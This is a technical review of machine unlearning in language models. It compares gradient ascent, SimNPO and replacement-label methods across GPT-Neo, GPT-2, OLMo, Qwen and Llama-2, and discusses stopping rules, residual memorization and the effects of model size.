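Memorization accuracy is the share of next tokens in a passage that the model predicts correctly when given the true text up to that point. A prediction is correct if the token the model ranks as most probable is the one in the passage.

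Extraction likelihood measures recitation without this help. The model receives only the beginning of a passage and writes the rest with greedy decoding. The score is the share of 10-token runs in its continuation that also occur in the true remainder, averaged over 190 cut points:

$$\mathrm{EL}_{10} = \frac{1}{190}\sum_{t=1}^{190}\frac{\text{10-token runs in continuation } t \text{ that occur in the remainder}}{\text{all 10-token runs in continuation } t}.$$

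The two scores fall at very different rates. If a model guessed each token correctly with probability $m$, independently of the others, it would guess ten in a row correctly with probability $m^{10}$. That is 0.51 for $m = 0.934$ but 0.016 for $m = 0.66$. Correct guesses cluster in real text, so measured extraction likelihoods are higher, but a moderate loss of accuracy still breaks up most long runs.

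Jang and colleagues stop a run when the model's average on both scores over the 32 passages is no higher than its average over 10,000 passages it never saw in training. The rule uses unseen text as the reference instead of a model retrained without the 32 passages. The table gives both scores, in percent, before unlearning, at an earlier stop and at the end.

| | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
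| Extraction likelihood before | 30.9 | 67.6 | 70.4 |
| Memorization accuracy before | 77.4 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| **Updates at the earlier stop** | 11.0 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Extraction likelihood | 3.7 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Memorization accuracy | 50.1 | 62.2 | 66.0 |
| **Updates to satisfy the rule** | 17.2 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| Extraction likelihood | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Memorization accuracy | 27.4 | 30.4 | 31.0 |
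| Threshold, extraction likelihood | 4.99 | 5.68 | 5.53 |
| Threshold, memorization accuracy | 29.94 | 33.27 | 34.02 |

### What the earlier stop left

At 5.4 updates, exactly half the full run, the 2.7B model's extraction likelihood had fallen from 70.4% to 13.0%, 88% of the way to its threshold. Memorization accuracy had fallen from 93.4% to 66.0%, only 46% of the way to its threshold. A developer who looked only at extraction likelihood would have thought unlearning was nearly done in the 2.7B model and finished in the 125M model. The 125M model's extraction likelihood was 3.7%, already under its threshold, but the model still predicted half of all next tokens correctly. At every size, the run continued because memorization accuracy had not yet reached its threshold.

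Memorization accuracy also fell faster in the second part of each run. The 2.7B model lost about 5.1 points per update before the earlier stop and 6.5 after it, while the 125M model's loss per update rose from 2.5 to 3.7 points. This is consistent with gradient ascent starting slowly on confident predictions, though accuracy would also fall faster if many correct tokens stopped being the model's top prediction at about the same time.

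It is uncertain how much of the 66.0% is residual knowledge, because the score on unseen text is a poor stand-in for the score of a model retrained without these passages. The passages are easy to extract partly because many are boilerplate such as licences, legal notices and publishers' addresses. A model trained without one particular copy would still have been trained on others, so it would predict these passages better than average text. Jang and colleagues set the earlier stop at the point where GPT-Neo reproduced the passages less than OPT, a family of Meta models trained partly on a deduplicated version of the Pile. The 2.7B OPT model scored 69.2% on the same passages. OPT may have been trained on each passage once, so its score isn't a clean reference either, but it suggests that a retrained GPT-Neo could score well above 34%.

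The threshold also depends heavily on the unseen text used to set it. Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a version of the Pile that lacks its copyrighted books, subtitles and some web pages. For the 2.7B model, the memorization-accuracy threshold was 55.5% instead of 34.0%. Gradient ascent at the same learning rate needed 6.2 updates instead of 10.8, even though they also required a third measure to pass. Jang and colleagues list the dependence on unseen text among their limitations.

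### One average for 32 passages

The rule applies to the average over the passages in a run, so some can remain well memorized if others fall very low. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, looked at the individual scores after gradient ascent on 32 passages in the 1.3B model. The average had met the threshold of about 33%, but five passages still had a memorization accuracy above 60%, and eight were below 10%.

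Bărbulescu and Triantafillou counted every passage scoring above 60% or below 15% as an outlier in their runs with 16 passages, because a suspiciously low score also reveals that a passage was unlearned. Gradient ascent left an average of 5.0 outliers in the 125M model, 4.6 in the 1.3B model and 7.0 in the 2.7B model, so the larger models did not forget more evenly.

The proposed remedy, selective gradient ascent, changes only which passages each update uses. After each epoch, it recomputes every passage's score and applies the next update to those above a set limit. If none remain above the limit but the average is still too high, it uses the most memorized passages. The outliers fell to between 0.8 and 1.8, while running time rose by about a third in the 2.7B model. Much of the memorization that plain gradient ascent left in these runs therefore resulted from how it divided its updates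 among the passages.

### Eight kinds of text

Jang and colleagues also ran unlearning on the 1.3B model for a fixed ten epochs, using eight passages from one domain of the Pile at a time and again averaging five draws. The same model needed an average of 12.6 updates for eight passages of mixed origin, so ten is slightly short.

| Domain | Extraction likelihood before | After 10 epochs | Change in benchmark accuracy |
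|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 60.4 | 12.1 | −1.1 |
| GitHub, code | 63.9 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| GitHub, licences | 75.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Enron emails | 77.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Books3 | 70.2 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 67.8 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| USPTO (patents) | 59.4 | 0.0 | −4.5 |
| PubMed Central | 71.8 | 0.0 | −2.8 |

The last column shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on nine standard benchmarks of reasoning and reading. Unlearning structured text such as email headers and code reduced the model's general ability less than unlearning ordinary prose did.

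FreeLaw is the exception on forgetting, and strong initial recitation doesn't explain it, because its starting score was among the lowest. The five FreeLaw draws ended between 2.4% and 24.1%, with two under the 1.3B threshold. One possible reason is repetition. The printed FreeLaw example is the standard notice at the head of US Supreme Court opinions, which a model would have read many times even if it were retrained without the eight passages. But software licences are at least as repetitive, and they went to zero. Jang and colleagues leave the question open. They also report no memorization accuracy for this comparison, and the 125M model at its earlier stop showed that a model can have a very low extraction likelihood and still get half the tokens right.

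A sample from Books3 shows what a low extraction likelihood looks like. The 1.3B model received the first 100 tokens of a page of HarperCollins addresses. Before unlearning, it reproduced the rest almost perfectly, apart from errors in two web addresses. Afterwards, it reproduced about 3% of the rest. It began the Canadian web address correctly, gave it an Australian ending, and then produced lines like "Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome." In another sample, it repeated one clause about "a CG art project" over and over, and in a third, it continued a blogger's biography with fluent sentences about a British singer.

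The model continues from its own output, so one early wrong token can make the rest of the text wrong. The failed recitation is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict what comes next in the address list if given the correct text up to that point. Memorization accuracy measures this, and it was still about 30% at the end of the main runs.

### Damage at the three sizes

Jang and colleagues measured the damage to the models' general abilities in several ways, including perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. On held-out text from the Pile, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 577.6 for the 125M model by the end of the run, and from 10.4 to 17.9 for the 2.7B model.

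The small model's result is hard to count as forgetting. The thresholds come from the original model's performance on unseen text, so a model that has become worse at predicting all text can satisfy the rule without forgetting the 32 passages in particular. The small model's score on four dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6, while the 2.7B model's fell from 11.5 to 11.1. Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are "strong unlearners".

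That conclusion did not hold for OPT. When Lee and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the 2.7B OPT model, its dialogue score fell from 13.7 to 1.2, while the score of GPT-Neo of the same size stayed at 12.3. They suspect that GPT-Neo was more resistant because its training data contained duplicates and came from a narrower range of sources.

Larger forget sets also harmed models of every size. Unlearning one draw of 128 passages at once lowered the 2.7B model's benchmark average from 52.3% to 34.8%. Splitting the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and unlearning them in turn avoided nearly all of this harm. The later groups needed only one or two epochs each, because the updates for the first group had already weakened recitation of passages outside it. Jang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the passages resemble one another.

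### Fewer updates, more compute

An update of a large model costs more than an update of a small one. A standard estimate of training compute is

$$C = 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens processed. With 6,400 tokens per update,

$$C_{125\text{M}} = 6 \times (1.25\times10^{8}) \times (17.2 \times 6400) \approx 8.3\times10^{13},$$

$$C_{2.7\text{B}} = 6 \times (2.7\times10^{9}) \times (10.8 \times 6400) \approx 1.12\times10^{15}.$$

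The 2.7B run needs 0.63 times as many updates as the 125M run but has 21.6 times the weights, so it takes about 13.6 times the compute. Jang and colleagues report a lower figure for the small model, $5.28\times10^{13}$ operations, which corresponds to its 11.0 updates at the earlier stop and would raise the ratio to about 21. Running time grows more slowly than compute. With 16 passages, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou needed 7 minutes for gradient ascent on the 125M model and 22 minutes on the 2.7B model. Both runs use far less compute than pretraining, which for the 2.7B OPT model took roughly four million times as much as the unlearning run.

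### Why larger models might need fewer updates

The trend is the opposite of what one would expect from starting confidence alone. The 2.7B model initially predicted 93.4% of next tokens correctly, compared with 77.4% for the 125M model, so its accuracy had further to fall, and gradient ascent is slow to change confident predictions. Yet the 2.7B model lost about 5.8 points per update over the whole run, twice as many as the 125M model.

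Part of the explanation may be that the same learning rate is a bigger step in a bigger model. With an optimizer of the Adam type, which Lee and colleagues used in their repetition, each update changes the loss on the forget set by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} |g_i|,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$. If two models have gradients of the same overall length, spread evenly over their weights, this sum grows with the square root of $N$. For 21.6 times the weights, that makes it 4.6 times as large. Real gradients are neither equal in length nor evenly spread, so the factor is only indicative. But it means that the main comparison varies the effective size of an update along with the size of the model. Giving each model its own best learning rate would separate the two, and Jang and colleagues varied the rate only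 for the 1.3B model.

The thresholds are also slightly more lenient for the larger models. The 2.7B model can stop at 34.0%, while the 125M model has to fall to 29.9%. Late in its run, the 125M model covers that four-point difference in about one update.

The trend is less regular than the main result implies. Jang and colleagues list every run for five forget set sizes, and their averages are as follows.

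| Passages | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 18.8 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 10.8 |
| 128 | 16.8 | 7.4 | 9.2 |

The 125M model always needs the most updates, but with 1 passage and with 128 the 1.3B model needs fewer than the 2.7B model. Lee and colleagues found the same order with 32 passages, where the three GPT-Neo sizes needed 10.4, 5.4 and 6.2 updates and the OPT models needed 8.4, 5.6 and 6.2. The consistent result is a gap between the smallest model and the other two. Later studies on other data disagree about the effect of size. Di Gennaro and colleagues found similar degrees of forgetting at all sizes, while *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) found that larger models kept more of the underlying text.

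### The learning rate

In an appendix, Jang and colleagues varied the learning rate over ten-epoch runs, with 32 passages in the 1.3B model and three random draws. Higher rates made the model forget faster but substantially damaged its general abilities. Lower rates preserved those abilities, but the model did not reach the threshold in ten epochs. They chose 0.00005 as the best compromise. *Selective Forgetting* (2024), which reused their thresholds, chose the same value from three candidates.

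At a learning rate of 0.00005, the 1.3B model needed 13 to 15 updates in the main runs, so failure within this test's ten epochs does not show that a lower rate would fail in a longer run. Still, the appendix and the main runs together change one factor at a time. The memorization left after a short run shrank when the run continued at the same rate, and also when the rate increased but the number of updates stayed fixed. Some memorization therefore remained both because there were too few updates and because the updates were too small. For verbatim recitation, correcting either problem removed most of it.

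It is harder to tell from extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy whether the objective left anything else behind, because both depend only on the most probable token. Lee and colleagues proposed averaging the probabilities of the correct tokens instead, and compared the measures by sampling text from three unlearned copies of the 2.7B model. They unlearned each copy with their own method, which adds a retain loss to gradient ascent, and stopped it at the threshold of a different measure. The copies stopped at the extraction-likelihood and memorization-accuracy thresholds produced text closer to the original than the copy stopped at the probability threshold. In one printed example, the copy stopped at the extraction-likelihood threshold still reproduced a software licence nearly word for word.

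Jang and colleagues also tested only whether a model could recite a passage, although they call their method knowledge unlearning. A model that can no longer recite the HarperCollins page correctly may still answer "Toronto" when asked where the publisher's Canadian office is, but they did not ask such questions.

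## Synthetic biographies and real facts: frequency and model size under a fixed budget

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach unlearned questions and answers about invented people and found that the models could often still complete those people's biographies, especially when the biographies had appeared frequently in training. Larger models also kept more of the biographies, which seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer updates to unlearn.

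### Ten thousand invented people

Each biography has six sentences, which give a person's birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. Krishnan and colleagues drew the values at random from lists and generated 10,000 biographies, with six questions about each person. They then trained four models from scratch for 100 epochs, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The models had 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights.

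The models were trained on every biography but on questions about only half of the people, who made up the retain set. The other half was split into three groups of about 1,670 people each: a high-count group, a low-count group, and a utility group used to measure side effects. Biographies in the high-count group appeared ten times as often as those in the low-count group. The models had to answer questions about all three groups from the biographies alone. By the end of training, they scored about 99% on completing biographies and about 80% on these questions, as measured by ROUGE-L. Scores for the high-count and low-count groups were nearly equal.

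Because the attributes are random, residual knowledge is easy to recognize, even without a retrained model for comparison. Employers came from a list of Fortune 500 companies, so a model that had never seen a biography would name the right one about once in 500 attempts. Partial credit for shared words could raise its score slightly, but any accuracy well above that comes from residual knowledge.

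Each unlearning run targeted one attribute in either the high-count or the low-count group. The forget loss covered only the answers to the questions, and the retain loss used questions about the same attribute from the retain set. All runs lasted 20 epochs in batches of 16, or about 2,100 updates if each epoch covered a whole group. This is far more than in the TOFU or GPT-Neo runs. The two smaller models also had a learning rate of 0.0002, 20 times the usual rate for TOFU. Too few updates or too small a step is therefore unlikely to explain what these two models kept, although only longer runs or higher rates could rule it out.

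### Lost answers and surviving biographies

The main published example is gradient ascent on employers in the 20M model. Question-answering accuracy fell well below 20% for both frequency groups, but on biography completion, accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the high-count group than for the low-count group. A developer who tested only the questions would have concluded that frequency made no difference. Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with SimNPO and at the other model sizes.

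Refusal training taught the models to answer "I don't know", but their accuracy in completing biographies never fell below 98% for either group.

The runs also reduced performance on the utility group, which was in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Question answering for this group fell by about 25% and biography completion by about 10%, while accuracy on the retain set stayed above 99%. Some of the fall in the target group's answers therefore probably reflects a weaker ability to answer questions about anyone whose questions were absent from training, rather than the loss of particular facts.

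### Why a fact can fail one prompt and pass another

A question and the opening of a biography are different texts, so the model can give the same answer a different probability after each. Let $z_q$ be the logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest competitor after the question, and $z_b$ the same difference after the biography's opening. If a small update moves the weights along the slope of $z_q$, it changes both:

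$$\Delta z_b \approx \kappa\,\Delta z_q, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\nabla z_q \cdot \nabla z_b}{\|\nabla z_q\|^2}.$$

Here $\nabla z_q$ is the gradient of $z_q$ with respect to all the weights. The overlap $\kappa$ is 1 if the answer weakens equally in both formats, and 0 if the two formats depend on separate weights.

Suppose that $\kappa = 0.5$ and that, after the biography's opening, $z_b$ is 3 for a rare fact and 6 for a frequent one. With only two possible tokens, these are probabilities of 95% and 99.8%, so greedy decoding gives the right answer in both cases. Now let unlearning lower $z_q$ by 8 for each fact. Then $z_b$ falls by 4, which leaves the rare fact at −1, or 27%, and the frequent fact at 2, or 88%. Greedy decoding in the biography now gets only the frequent fact right. The numbers are invented, and $\kappa$ would change during a real run, but they show how a difference in frequency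 can have no effect on accuracy until unlearning begins.

Refusal training can affect the biography even less. It only has to make "I don't know" more probable than the employer's name after a question, and that phrase would be an odd continuation of "worked at". Krishnan and colleagues suggest that their models simply memorized the phrase, which had never appeared in pretraining.

A similar split occurs without any unlearning objective. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one new fact after another. The model stopped giving some of the older facts in answer to any test question. When the training consisted of repeated statements, a plain statement of such a fact still kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned it. In most failed answers, the model gave the newest fact instead.

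One remedy is to test more formats. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) counts a fact as forgotten only if no query reveals it. The queries include direct questions, reversed questions that give the fact and ask for the topic, and indirect questions that never name the topic. Each comes in 15 variants, five of them fill-in-the-blank. By this standard, the employers that still appeared in biography completions would not count as forgotten.

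### Repetition and varied wording

In the biography experiment, the high-count group's facts appeared ten times as often and also in more wordings, because Krishnan and colleagues increased the count by writing each person's biography again with newly drawn sentence templates. The variety may also matter. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* found only three facts that disappeared from the answers when training had used varied examples. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) likewise argues that how training data presents a fact may affect how hard it is to unlearn.

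Repetition alone can also slow forgetting, at least when a model forgets passively while training on other data. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, added images to a classifier's training and measured how long an attacker could detect that the model had trained on them. The attack's precision took about 20,000 further updates to drop below 70% for images repeated ten times, but was already below 70% after 200 updates for images seen once. A fair test for unlearning would compare ten copies of one biography with ten rewritten versions.

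### Real facts in OLMo-7B

The frequency of real facts in training data is usually unknown, because most developers do not publish that data. An exception is OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often the subject and the answer of a question occurred within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma. They did this for questions about national capitals and book authors, and for ZSRE, a collection of general questions based on Wikipedia.

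For each kind of fact, they unlearned either a high-count or a low-count set of up to 100 facts and used medium-count facts for the retain loss. The table gives the median number of co-occurrences.

| Facts | Low count | Medium count | High count | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| General facts (ZSRE) | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 | 172 |

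"China" and "Beijing" occur together about 28 million times, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. These counts are only a rough guide to how often the corpus states a fact. *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice* is in the low-count set with 128 co-occurrences because the search used the full title and missed texts that call the play *Othello*. Many texts also mention China and Beijing without saying that Beijing is the capital.

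Before unlearning begins, a model has probably learned frequent facts more firmly than rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicted whether OLMo recalled a fact, and that the link grew stronger during pretraining. But *LMEnt* (2025) found that models lost some facts with over 1,000 mentions and learned others with ten or fewer.

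Krishnan and colleagues asked the unlearned models paraphrased questions and scored the generated answers. They also showed the models a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. Both scores are relative to the model's score before unlearning.

When runs lost the same amount of general ability, the score for generated answers usually fell less for high-count facts than for low-count ones. In the runs where it fell for high-count facts, their true-or-false score stayed at 99% or above. A model could therefore stop producing "Beijing" when asked for China's capital but still rate that answer as correct. Both scores fell further for low-count facts. The pattern was least clear for book authors, because their frequency ratio is the smallest and the title problem makes the pattern harder to see.

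The true-or-false test probably overstates how much knowledge remained. Every test item proposed a correct answer, so a model that always preferred "True" would get a perfect score. One of the ten worked examples at the start of the prompt is also wrong, marking as false the claim that sharks are not mammals. But a general preference for "True" cannot fully explain the results, because the low-count facts scored lower on the same test. Adding an equal number of wrong answers would show how much of the 99% score came from knowledge.

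In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), error rates after unlearning were higher on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, so knowledge does not always survive best in the true-or-false format. That experiment removed scientific claims instead of simple facts, and its true-or-false questions presumably included false statements, so a model could not get them all right by always answering "True".

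The effect on the model's other abilities also depended on the test format. Question answering without examples in the prompt deteriorated most, while scores on two short multiple-choice benchmarks did not fall. During the search for workable settings, OLMo-7B collapsed more often than it forgot effectively, and the multiple-choice scores did not show which runs had damaged its ordinary answers.

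### Model size in the biography experiment

The gap between question answering and biography completion was wider in larger GPT-2 models. After gradient ascent or SimNPO, larger models answered fewer questions about the target group, relative to their performance before unlearning, but completed more of its biographies. These results are averages over four attributes and three random seeds. At each size, models retained more about the high-count group than the low-count group.

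The comparison is flawed because the four models did not have the same training budget. With gradient ascent, the 20M and 50M models had a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain-loss weight of 20, while the 124M and 210M models had 0.00008 and 25. A lower learning rate and a higher retain-loss weight could each preserve biographies at any model size.

The 124M model's lower learning rate may not have made its updates weaker than the 20M model's. By the rough estimate given for GPT-Neo, the effect of an update at a fixed learning rate grows with the square root of the number of weights. Going from 20M to 124M weights would then multiply the effect by 2.5, and the 2.5-fold cut in the rate would cancel that increase. Comparing only models with the same settings avoids this problem, but then the larger model has at most 2.5 times as many weights as the smaller one.

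### Similar forgetting at four sizes of Qwen

Di Gennaro and colleagues compared a higher range of model sizes, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on TOFU, then used either SimNPO or MASC, their own method with automatic stopping, to make it unlearn 20 of the dataset's authors. They measured exact recall with ROUGE scores on the original questions, and recall beyond the training wording with scores on paraphrased questions.

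Before unlearning, according to the fitted curves, a 14-fold increase in the number of weights roughly doubled the recall score on the original questions and raised it by about a third on paraphrases. Unlearning removed most of these differences. The table shows values calculated from the curves fitted after unlearning. Utility is TOFU's combined score for knowledge the model should keep.

| Method and score | 0.5B | 7B |
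|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, original questions | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SimNPO, paraphrased questions | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO, utility | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| MASC, original questions | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| MASC, paraphrased questions | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| MASC, utility | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The curves fit the utility scores well but the recall scores poorly. We would expect the poor fit if recall varied somewhat from model to model without a trend with size. However, with only four sizes, the test could miss a small trend.

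Under MASC, recall is similar across models partly because the stopping rule brings every model to a similar point on a closely related measure. SimNPO has no such rule, so its flat scores are stronger evidence.

Equal scores do not show that the models kept equal amounts of knowledge. Before any training on TOFU, the 0.5B model scored 0.198 on the original questions and the 7B model scored 0.425. After unlearning, the 7B model scored slightly below this baseline, while the 0.5B model scored almost twice its own. The 0.5B model may have kept more facts, or it may have kept only TOFU's answer style, which a model retrained without the 20 authors would also have. Telling these apart would require a retrained reference model at each size, and Di Gennaro and colleagues report one only for Llama-2-7B.

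On that model, the forget-quality test distinguished the unlearned models from the reference. The average p-value was about $3\times10^{-7}$ for MASC and $5\times10^{-24}$ for SimNPO, both far below the 0.05 needed to pass.

### How the findings on size fit together

Jang and colleagues counted updates to measure how quickly the model unlearned, and they tested it in the same format that gradient ascent had trained on. Krishnan and colleagues fixed the number of epochs and measured what knowledge remained, using a format that had not appeared in unlearning.

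In the earlier formula, one step of plain gradient descent lowers $z_q$ by an amount proportional to $\eta\|\nabla z_q\|^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The size of this drop determines how soon the answer fails. How much of the biography is lost by then depends on the overlap $\kappa$. A larger model could forget the answers to the trained questions faster and also have a smaller overlap.

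Suppose each update lowers $z_q$ by 0.5 in a small model, where $\kappa$ is 0.5, and by 1 in a large model, where $\kappa$ is 0.25. Lowering $z_q$ by 8 then takes 16 updates in the small model and 8 in the large one. Over those updates, $z_b$ falls by 4 in the small model and by 2 in the large one, so the large model keeps more of the biography. If both models ran for 16 updates, $z_b$ would fall by 4 in each. A study could therefore find no difference in what remained if it compared the models after the same number of updates, but it would find a clear difference if it compared them after the same loss of answers.

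Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) provide some independent evidence, in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, that larger models respond faster to training. They trained models of various sizes on the same text and found that larger ones needed fewer passes to memorize 90% of it, even at the same learning rate. The idea that the overlap is smaller in larger models is more speculative. A smaller overlap would produce the trend in the biography experiment, but neither Jang and colleagues nor Krishnan and colleagues measured the overlap.

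The Qwen results also fit this account. SimNPO and MASC reduced the trained answers to about the same level at every size, and the larger models lost less of their other abilities. Results on paraphrased questions show that the change extended beyond the exact wording used in training, but because this test also used questions, it doesn't show whether the models could complete a biography.

Other comparisons suggest that the effect of size also depends on the model and the test. In *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), unlearning lowered a 70-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy on the computer-security questions in WMDP from 53.0% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general-knowledge benchmark fell by only 0.2 points. Unlearning can therefore suppress a very large model's multiple-choice answers with little loss on general-knowledge questions, but this result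 doesn't show what the model would reveal in another format. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. For one unlearning method, going from 7 to 13 billion weights left one measure of recall unchanged at 42.38% and roughly doubled two others. The effect of size varied in both strength and direction between model families.

Older work on passive forgetting gives some evidence that larger models retain more. Tirumala and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 13 billion weights once on a batch of new text, then resumed ordinary training. Next-token accuracy on the batch fell quickly at first, then leveled off at a higher value in larger models. But larger models also predict unseen text from the same source more accurately, so part of that difference would exist without memory of the batch. Jagielski and colleagues found that size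 had little effect on forgetting in their image classifiers, possibly because even the smallest was large enough to memorize well.

These experiments also differ in where the models' knowledge came from. The Qwen models learned about TOFU's fictional authors in a brief fine-tuning run, whereas GPT-Neo and OLMo-7B learned the target knowledge in pretraining. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, includes pretrained knowledge because it may be considerably harder or easier to unlearn than fine-tuned knowledge. The biography experiment could more directly separate how fast a model unlearns from how much it retains if researchers tuned the learning rate for each model size, stopped every run at the same question-answering score, and then compared how much of the biographies each model could complete.

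## Harry Potter in Llama 2: recall over 120 updates

Unlearning can remove knowledge in one format but not another, and it can also remove knowledge at different points in the same run. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books and published measurements for every 20 updates in *Who's Harry Potter?*. On average, most of the recall was gone after 20 updates, but some individual associations had barely changed. They released the finished model for outside testing, and other researchers later found further knowledge of the books in it.

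"Who's Harry Potter?" used replacement labels because gradient ascent had not given promising results on this task, and it suggests two reasons. A model can predict most words in a novel from ordinary English, without knowing the plot, so penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would mainly damage its use of that phrase. Gradient ascent is also slow to lower the probability of a confident prediction, and doing so may just raise the probability of another. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering "Ron" would raise "Hermione".

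### Building the replacement labels

For every token in the books, Eldan and Russinovich estimated a generic prediction, the word that a model not trained on the books would have predicted. They did this in two ways and combined the results.

The first way uses a copy of the model that knows the books better. They trained this reinforced model for three epochs on about 3.1 million tokens, of which 2.1 million were the books and the rest synthetic blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt points to Harry Potter. A token whose logit is higher in the reinforced model is probably specific to the books, so the formula lowers it:

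$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}}).$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits, one for every possible next token, and $\alpha$ is 5. As an invented example, suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 12 and "his" a logit of 9, and the reinforced model gives them 13 and 9. The generic logits are then 7 and 9, so "his" becomes the label. Without the maximum in the formula, a token whose logit had fallen by 1 would gain 5, which could promote an unsuitable word.

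This method fails when the reinforced model only changes the order of two names. If the reinforced model uses the plot to predict "Hermione" where the original model predicted "Ron", the formula lowers the score for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" in place. The method also fails when the original model already gives its prediction a very high probability, because further training then hardly changes that prediction. Used alone, the method had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends.

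The second way uses a dictionary. GPT-4 listed expressions peculiar to the books from random passages and suggested a neutral replacement for each, which gave about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". The original model's predictions on the translated passages then replaced $v_{\text{base}}$ in the formula. The token with the highest resulting logit became the label.

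During the final fine-tuning, the model still receives the original text as input and learns to predict these labels as its continuation. In one printed passage, which has already named Hermione and Ron, the label for "Harry" is "Jack". Where the characters direct their wands into every nook, the label for "wands" is "gaze".

When a name recurs, translation can require a sentence that begins with "Harry" to end with him introducing himself as "Jon", and a model trained on such labels wrote inconsistent text. Eldan and Russinovich therefore excluded each dictionary term from the loss after its first appearance in a block, so if a 512-token block names Harry ten times, only the first "Harry" contributes to the loss. They also lowered the logits of replacements that had already occurred.

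The run had no retain set. Most labels are close to what the original model would have predicted, which probably explains why the model's general abilities suffered little. Among seven standard benchmarks, the largest fall over 120 updates was from 0.440 to 0.414, on a set of science questions. Using the dictionary alone could achieve the same level of forgetting, but only with larger losses on most of these benchmarks.

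### How long the run was

The final fine-tuning used batches of eight 512-token blocks and added up the gradients from 16 batches before each update, so one update covered $8 \times 16 \times 512 = 65{,}536$ tokens. An epoch of 3.1 million tokens takes about 47 updates, so the stated two epochs take about 95. The published measurements run to 120 updates (2.5 epochs), and the paper recommends roughly 150 (3.2 epochs). Eldan and Russinovich do not explain the difference, but it doesn't affect the order in which the associations faded.

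The learning rate was 0.000001, ten times lower than the usual rate for TOFU. With an Adam-type optimizer, 120 updates at this rate could move any one weight by at most about 0.00012, less than a fifth of the limit for a 65-update TOFU run. The run took one or two GPU-hours, depending on which of the paper's figures is right, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining.

### Two familiarity scores

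Eldan and Russinovich measured recall in two ways. One was completion familiarity, for which GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts from random passages of the books and the model completed them. A completion scored 1 if it revealed a name or detail unique to the books, and 0.2 if it introduced a typical theme, such as wizardry, without a hint in the prompt. Lucky guesses and unrelated completions scored 0. The familiarity score is the average of these scores.

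Probability familiarity is the total probability the model gives to next tokens specific to the books, averaged over 30 prompts. The likely next tokens for each prompt were sorted by hand into book-specific and generic ones. The table shows both familiarity scores and how the probability of "magic" after the words "Harry Potter studies" changed over the run.

| Updates | Completion familiarity | Probability familiarity | "magic" |
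|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.244 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.219 |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.183 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.178 |
| 80 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

After 20 updates, average completion familiarity had fallen by 86%, but the probability of "magic" had fallen by only 2%. After 60 updates, average familiarity had fallen by 94%, while "magic" kept 79% of its original probability.

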